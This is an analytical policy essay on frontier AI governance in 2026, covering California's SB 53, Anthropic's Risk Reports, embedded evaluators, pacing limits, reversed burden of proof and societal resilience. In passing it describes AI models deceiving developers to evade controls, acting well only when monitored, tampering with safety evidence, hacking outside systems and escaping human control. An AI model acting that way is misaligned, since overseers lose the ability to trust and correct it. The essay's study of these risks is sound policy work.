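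Each developer still decides how much its framework demands. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company that promises a lot can be fined for missing a step, even though it would have complied by promising little and doing it.

California's incident rule would also exclude many near misses. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside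 a test meant to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under this law. The EU code covers serious security breaches, such as stolen weights, even if they injure no one.

Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a developer may not use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, so the law can protect someone who turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for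 reports.

The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which may leave out an engineer on another team who notices a problem. But it has an advantage over the other duties in the table, because the information does not have to pass through managers who might prefer to keep it quiet.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Besides giving test results, each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

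Anthropic must also use the reports to describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had previously reported, decisions it made between reports to use risky new models internally, and any goals it missed. This should expose lapses like the missing weapons filters on contractor chats, which were disclosed in August 2026 after the gap had ended in April. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so a misleading public report would have many potential critics inside the company.

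The goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says they are not "hard commitments", but it grades its progress publicly and keeps old versions of the roadmap online. It also says it will try not to lower goals simply because it failed to reach them.

The Roadmap is an attempt to get teams to prepare early, as the biological weapons threshold did, without making the work wait for a test result. It may create less urgency because a company chooses the dates in its own roadmap and can change them, whereas the deadline set by a capability threshold depends on how fast models improve.

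Regular reports do not solve the timing problem either. In Anthropic's example of ninefold annual growth, effective compute triples in the six months that can pass between reports. At double that pace, it grows ninefold in those six months, so a company's models could change a great deal after a report describes them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who work inside a company can follow changes as they happen. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that AI companies accept *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with them and recommends that legislation include them, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

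METR's work at Anthropic that autumn shows that such access can let outsiders study a change in the whole organisation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and then combine the results into public assessments of the industry.

An embedded evaluator could also notice dangers that build up through use, such as a model gradually gaining permission to change more of a company's systems. But under a voluntary arrangement the company can narrow the evaluator's access at any time, and METR lost its chance to finish checking how Anthropic divided its compute. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share the staff's assumptions.

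The White House accord is vaguer about access. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy leading models:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
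- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

None of this depends on a model first reaching a dangerous level. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That seems generous, because as Mascellino describes the accord, a company could satisfy it with an auditor who visits once a year.

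The accord is also unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may carry out assessments or what makes an assessor independent. An assessor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might profit from stricter standards, but the criticism is still sound.

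Anthropic's policy is more specific about reviewers of its Risk Reports. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticisms as long as they do not reveal confidential information. The accord would be much stronger if its signatories adopted rules like these.

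### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Embedded evaluators examine a company more than any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should likewise cover large AI developers as organisations. Their sample rule applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

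Some dangers do not come from a particular model. A hostile state might steal a powerful training method, or an insider might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is very worrying alone. For example, one might be a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, and the other a weaker model that has it. A developer that tested them separately could miss the danger they pose together.

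A rule for models also has to define what counts as a new one. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new tools, and requiring a full safety report for every small change would be excessive. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could report on all its systems at regular intervals. Between those reports, it could also report any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or add substantial risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

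They compare AI companies with banks and drug makers. Once a drug is on the market, its maker can rarely make it more dangerous, but a badly run bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service is closer to the bank's product because the developer keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for weaknesses. The comparison also suggests a limit to overseeing whole companies, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were already doing that and still acted too late.

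One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading developers. Their answer is convincing, at least for developers within reach of the law.

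They have more trouble answering the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to small developers. They say leading companies would still need their own rules and society should make critical infrastructure harder to attack, but they admit they have no "very good answer" for everyone else. This objection has become more pressing since they wrote, because many of the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 used cheap open models. Under their proposal, regulators could learn a lot about where new capabilities are likely to appear, but much less about who has them two years later.

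### Thresholds that decide who is covered

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal still needs a spending threshold, just as SB 53 needs compute and revenue thresholds. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train one of the world's most capable models. A spending threshold would cover it, but it could fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. California would then require it to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about a model on release, but it would not have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of risk from internal use.

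Such mistakes usually cost less than mistakes about dangerous capabilities. Suppose that a dangerous model would cause $100 billion in harm, and compare two rules:

| | Reporting duty | Capability trigger that delays release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of applying it needlessly | $2 million | $1 billion |
| Share of the harm it would prevent | 10% | 90% |
| Cost of wrongly not applying it | $10 billion | $90 billion |
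| Chance of danger that justifies it | About 0.02% | About 1.1% |

The last row uses the earlier formula for acting under uncertainty. With these invented figures, requiring reports would make sense for any developer with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing such a model. Legislators can therefore set a scope condition well below the point where they expect danger, without knowing that point precisely.

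Mistakes about which developers a rule covers are also easier to find and correct than mistakes in a capability test. An accountant can check a company's revenue, and legislators can extend the law to a developer they left out, but nobody can recall openly released weights after discovering that a test was wrong. Correction comes too late, though, if a developer left out of the rule causes a catastrophe that its reports would have helped someone prevent.

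The table also shows that reporting prevents much less harm than safeguards do, which is partly why getting it wrong has minor consequences. If nobody acts on the reports, reporting prevents no harm at all.

When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the scope of SB 53, the law requires it to consider whether developers can tell early if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue and spending meet these criteria fairly well, unlike capability tests, which meet them badly. The Center for Data Innovation nevertheless wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time. That might follow the technology better than a fixed number, but a developer could escape its reporting duties by doing badly on a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule would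 discourage companies from looking for danger.

Capability thresholds can also determine when a standing duty becomes stricter. Anthropic's regular reports need no trigger, but its policy automatically requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. Otherwise, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is heavily redacted. The policy doesn't give the board or the Trust the same power to decide that a model is highly capable, so if the company's managers fail to notice that a model has crossed that threshold, a review is required only if the Trust asks for it.

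### What self-reporting leaves out

Without outside review, a company chooses the evidence, draws the conclusions and decides what the public may see. This is Williams and Freund's main criticism of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Even with access inside Anthropic, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

A report can also leave out important evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction, but readers may never learn about evidence that was never included.

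SB 53 handles redactions a little better. A developer can withhold information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so investigators could compare it with the published one after an accident. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

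Regulators could check some claims by asking developers for several related facts before training begins. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that developers disclose the expected dates, compute, data and capabilities of a large training run, along with who will test the model and how long they will have. Developers could share sensitive details with governments in confidence, such as how they protect their data centres.

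These facts should be consistent with each other. Suppose a developer says it will use 20,000 chips for 100 days, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, for a total of about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also describes a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives only 3.6 × 10^25. Failed experiments or later fine-tuning might explain the difference, but a regulator would at least know to ask about it. Government testers could also use the dates to reserve staff and equipment. Developers might reasonably worry about revealing their release plans to rivals, which is another reason to give some of the information only to governments.

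### Whether anyone acts on the reports

Under SB 53's reporting provisions, the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and may pass them to legislators and other agencies. It must keep summaries of internal risk secure but does not have to respond to them. The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a records request. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly account of the incidents without names, though omitting names may do little to hide the companies' identities when only a handful are involved.

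Companies can also ignore internal warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better channels for raising concerns would not have been enough if the people receiving those concerns were free to ignore them.

The best evidence from 2026 that disclosure can lead to action comes from the hacking incidents. The EU's AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were inadequate, and demanded more. The White House accord also calls for companies to make sure their models do not break into other systems, and Mascellino connects this wording to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In both cases the companies were describing something that had already gone wrong.

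Routine reports that changed a decision beforehand are harder to find. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated research threshold, so the review may have contributed. But three days before the review came out, the company had told investors that this might happen soon. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, not a report to outsiders.

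The US government may have used information from developers to stop other releases. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" releases of leading models on unspecified criteria. The administration had worked on a framework for vetting models before release, but Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that it planned to share the details only with selected companies. If ARI is right, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are stopping releases because of danger, politics or something else, and developers who have not seen the standard cannot prepare for it.

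Lawfare discusses a more open way to give someone the power to act. Every leading developer would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body under government supervision. The organisation could enforce its rules directly, and companies could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The danger is that the industry would control its own regulator, so much would depend on who ran the organisation and how willing the agency was to overrule it. Even so, a report that revealed a serious weakness would reach a body that could order the company to fix it without first proving that a model had crossed a threshold.

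## Proposals for a long critical period without a clear line

A government that receives reports knows more about what a company is doing, but the company still decides how fast to develop its models. Reports may not be enough if dangerous abilities arrive piecemeal over several years. Several proposals would therefore limit how fast developers improve their models, require them to argue that a model is safe before they continue, tighten safeguards in small steps, or strengthen society's defences against any model.

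### Limits on pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the statement and has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Another commentator in the piece prefers a speed limit to a pause but has "no idea" how to measure one.

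In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and because of the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

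Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists restraint alongside safety progress and risk evaluation, and restraint achieves little if nobody uses the time for the other two.

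In November Amodei proposed five principles for laws covering the leading developers, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

1. Companies assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and the government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
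4. A speed limit restricts the use of AI to improve AI.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

Under the speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reasons that AI's part in AI research ranges from writing code that filters data to building a successor that no human understands, and that the law needs "a principled way to draw a line" somewhere in between.

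### Whether a speed limit is a threshold

A direct limit on the rate of progress would be a threshold, and regulators would have as much trouble measuring the rate as Anthropic and METR did. A waiting period mostly avoids this. Researchers can still use the old model while they wait, so the delay depends on how much better the new one is:

delay per generation = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

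Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, researchers do 14 days of work at the old pace instead of the equivalent of 21. They then need about 4.7 days with the new model to make up the difference.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 30 days |
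| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The rule slows research most when AI is contributing most, without anyone having to measure the contribution. With a 90-day wait, it also limits how often one model can help build the next to about four times a year, though it doesn't limit how large each improvement is.

The rule still contains a threshold, because someone must decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could train five models, each 10 percent better than the last, and argue that none was a significant advance, although the fifth would be 61 percent better than the model the company started with. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

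In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. Applying this rule would not require judging the model's capability, but someone would still have to distinguish capabilities research from other work. Anthropic's version of the waiting period exempts safety and security work, according to Parekh, but a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

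Another of their options would avoid that distinction. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that each company published nearly all the code and results from its safety share, instead of deciding what counts as safety work. Having to publish would discourage companies from using that share to get ahead of rivals. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the percentages, so a measurement error would make the limit somewhat too tight or too loose but wouldn't switch it on or off.

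### Slowing down or stopping

Anthropic has begun a trial of a 14-day wait. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and begun moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, The Straits Times, 2026).

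Häggström considers the 14-day waits almost worthless. If AI escaped human control after six more generations, the waits would add at most 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. With a speed-up of 1.5 times per generation, they would add only 28 days, compared with the year or two Amodei had hoped for.

Häggström's deeper objection is that slowing down is not enough. He argues that a driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff nearby, but not where, should stop the car. Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because its benefits are large. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is also a trigger, but he states no test for it and names no outside judge.

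Driving more slowly in fog helps if the driver can then stop within the distance they can see. For AI, that distance is the warning that tests provide. In the earlier illustration with a 13-month delay, halving the speed of growth cut the required buffer from about 90-fold to 9.5-fold. A large slowdown could therefore make capability thresholds much more useful, but saving five days per generation would hardly change the buffer. If tests gave no warning, Häggström would be right that only stopping is safe.

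Other critics object to who is setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company was leading the race it wanted to slow. The November essay partly answers this by calling for a government agency that could stop a training run. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to stay in front, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from behind, but thinks the example has more influence if the company leads.

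Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it has not, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The roadmap containing this goal says that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how fast research proceeds. A rule for lengthening the 14 days would be the most useful thing to include in the policy, since Amodei has said only that the company may lengthen them.

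### Making the developer argue first

A *reversed burden of proof* would require a developer to show that risk is contained before continuing. Under an ordinary trigger, the developer may continue until somebody shows that a model has crossed a line.

"Stop if the chance of danger is 1 percent or more" and "continue only if it is below 1 percent" set the same probability threshold, but they differ when evidence is missing. A developer that runs no tests never triggers the first rule, but it cannot proceed under the second, which reverses the burden of proof. The second rule therefore gives developers much less reason to avoid looking for danger. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked partly this way, as its treatment of Claude Opus 4 showed.

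The strength of the evidence a developer needs depends on how likely the judge thinks danger is at the start. To lower a 5 percent chance of danger to below 1 percent, the developer needs evidence that is about five times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the judge starts at 20 percent, the evidence must be about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model. Two honest judges with different starting estimates could therefore read the same safety argument and reach opposite decisions.

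Anthropic recommends this approach for the whole industry. For models that could help novices make known weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could automate research, the argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the argument, so the developer should consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

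Some of these claims are very hard to support with tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attacks, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the attempts have to resemble what real attackers would do. Testers may be able to do this for automated attacks on a filter, but not for sabotage by a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of monitoring.

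The main objection is that a strict judge would block everything and a lenient one would approve any well-written document. A developer can limit this problem by making claims that are easier to test. For instance, it might claim that a model has no access to its successor's training, which an auditor can check, rather than that the model would never interfere with that training. Some uncertainty would remain, and a society that reversed the burden of proof would have to accept losing some safe and useful models.

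Who judges a risk assessment matters at least as much as the standard it is judged by. Anthropic's own managers judge its assessments, but its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make arguments about risk and whether those arguments are good enough. The company also wants countries to adopt consistent standards of evidence, so that developers cannot benefit from the weakest.

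An outside judge also needs enough staff, and the rule must specify what happens if the judge runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework with mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, a US government testing centre. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed a deadline. Suppose an agency can evaluate ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. Under this framework, five models would be released without a finished evaluation. If the burden were fully reversed, those five would have to wait, and the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a larger agency.

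Lifland and colleagues would eventually like independent assessors to enforce a limit on risk itself. They think this would be the best system if done well, partly because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but they warn that relying on the assessors' subjective judgements would leave more room for government incompetence or malice. They give the example of keeping existential risk below 1 percent a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11 percent, so the choice of number would be as contentious as the assessments.

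### Tightening safeguards in small steps

A developer can also split one demanding response into several smaller ones. Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with milder versions of the same safeguards, though it does not specify any.

Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100. One rule requires all of a set of safeguards at 40. Another requires a fifth of them at each of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The tests understate every model by 10 points, so each step comes too late. The table shows what share of the safeguards would be missing, compared with what each rule intended:

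| Model's true capability | One large step | Five small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 20% |
| 35 | 0% | 20% |
| 45 | 100% | 20% |
| 55 | 0% | 20% |
| 65 | 0% | 20% |

The missing shares add up to 100 percent under both rules, so small steps spread the error across more models without reducing the total. They reduce the harm only if one large gap does more harm than several small ones of the same combined size. If harm rises with the square of the gap, so that a gap five times as large does 25 times the harm, the five small steps lead to a fifth as much harm in total. That assumption seems reasonable when safeguards back each other up, since attackers who get past one layer may still meet another, but it is a poor one when safeguards work only as a complete set, like the walls of a vault.

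As with bank surcharges, small steps also give a company less reason to dispute a measurement. But someone has to choose and defend five thresholds instead of one. Anthropic's experience suggests this is difficult. The company used to define safety levels with lists of controls for future models, but stopped because the lists proved too rigid.

A more serious danger is that a company could keep adding modest safeguards and never reach a point where it had to stop, even though all of them together might be inadequate for the models it was building by then. A graded system therefore needs an upper limit beyond which more safeguards are not enough and the company has to stop. Setting that limit brings back the original problem of deciding where to draw a line.

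### Preparing society

Governments can reduce some risks without knowing how capable any model is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those improvements.

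Building resilience requires knowing what kinds of attack or failure to expect, but not which model will cause them or when. In the earlier illustration, criminals with cheap AI agents caused $600 million in expected harm a year. If faster software fixes halved their success rate and better backups halved the damage from each success, expected harm would fall to $150 million. The reduction would be the same whether the criminals used open models, stolen models or models from companies that ignore every safety policy.

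The attacks of autumn 2026 support part of this argument, since Britain's cyber agency thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. They are less encouraging about timing, because slow adoption limits the harm only when attackers are slow too. Criminals can start using a new tool within days, while organisations that change slowly also improve their defences slowly.

Some hazards may also have no adequate defence. Better hospitals and vaccines would reduce the damage from an engineered pathogen, but perhaps not enough. It is also unclear what would make a society resilient to AI systems that had escaped human control. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions a way to combine the two approaches, in which slowing AI development could allow time for precautions such as better security around biological laboratories.

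Governments can also prepare to regulate without doing so yet. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently if it becomes clear that regulation is needed. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States and China jointly prepare ways to verify an agreement on AI research. Such preparation is useful under almost any forecast. But "if it becomes clear" is an informal trigger, and the evidence on biological weapons has stayed unclear for a year and a half. A government that builds this capacity should also decide how sure it must be that regulation is needed before it acts.

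### Why keep triggers at all

Even people who want to slow AI development still rely on thresholds. In September, Amodei considered pacing development either by capping the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities or by blocking models that pass capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, whereas a cap only slows them down. Lifland and colleagues define pacing itself as controlling when AIs "above a specified capability level" appear.

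OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, also argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes its principle that passing "successive capability thresholds" should require demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair as long as the thresholds can move and nobody outside the company enforces them. Parekh notes that the essay gives no role to government.

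A threshold also gives staff a reason to finish difficult work by a certain time, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers. The six-week training delay may be another example. Anthropic announced the delay less than three weeks after declaring that it had met its automated research threshold, though Amodei said the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety.

Outsiders can also compare a company's conduct with a written threshold. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration drew attention partly because it was close to the policy's threshold. If the policy had required only "a strong argument", METR could still have called the argument weak, but readers would have found it harder to see why that mattered.

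Triggers are most valuable when a hazard begins abruptly or a decision cannot be undone. A hazard could plausibly begin abruptly when a model becomes able to copy itself and survive without human help, and publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. In these cases, a developer could combine a trigger with a reversed burden of proof by setting a cautious line in advance and refusing to cross it until outside assessors accept its safety argument.

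A law could combine that line with the other tools. Leading developers would have to wait 90 days before using any significantly more capable model to help build its successors. This would give assessors much more time to test the model than companies usually allow. Early warning signs would lead to extra monitoring, and only the most dangerous steps would need the assessors' approval. If the assessors missed a danger, DNA screening and better computer security would still offer some protection.

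How much safety the combined safeguards add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose the waiting period, the monitoring and the approval rule each have a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8 percent of the time. If one understaffed agency runs all three and its weakness causes every failure, they fail together 20 percent of the time. To get the benefit of several safeguards, a government would therefore need to assign them to different bodies, each with its own staff and its own access to the companies.
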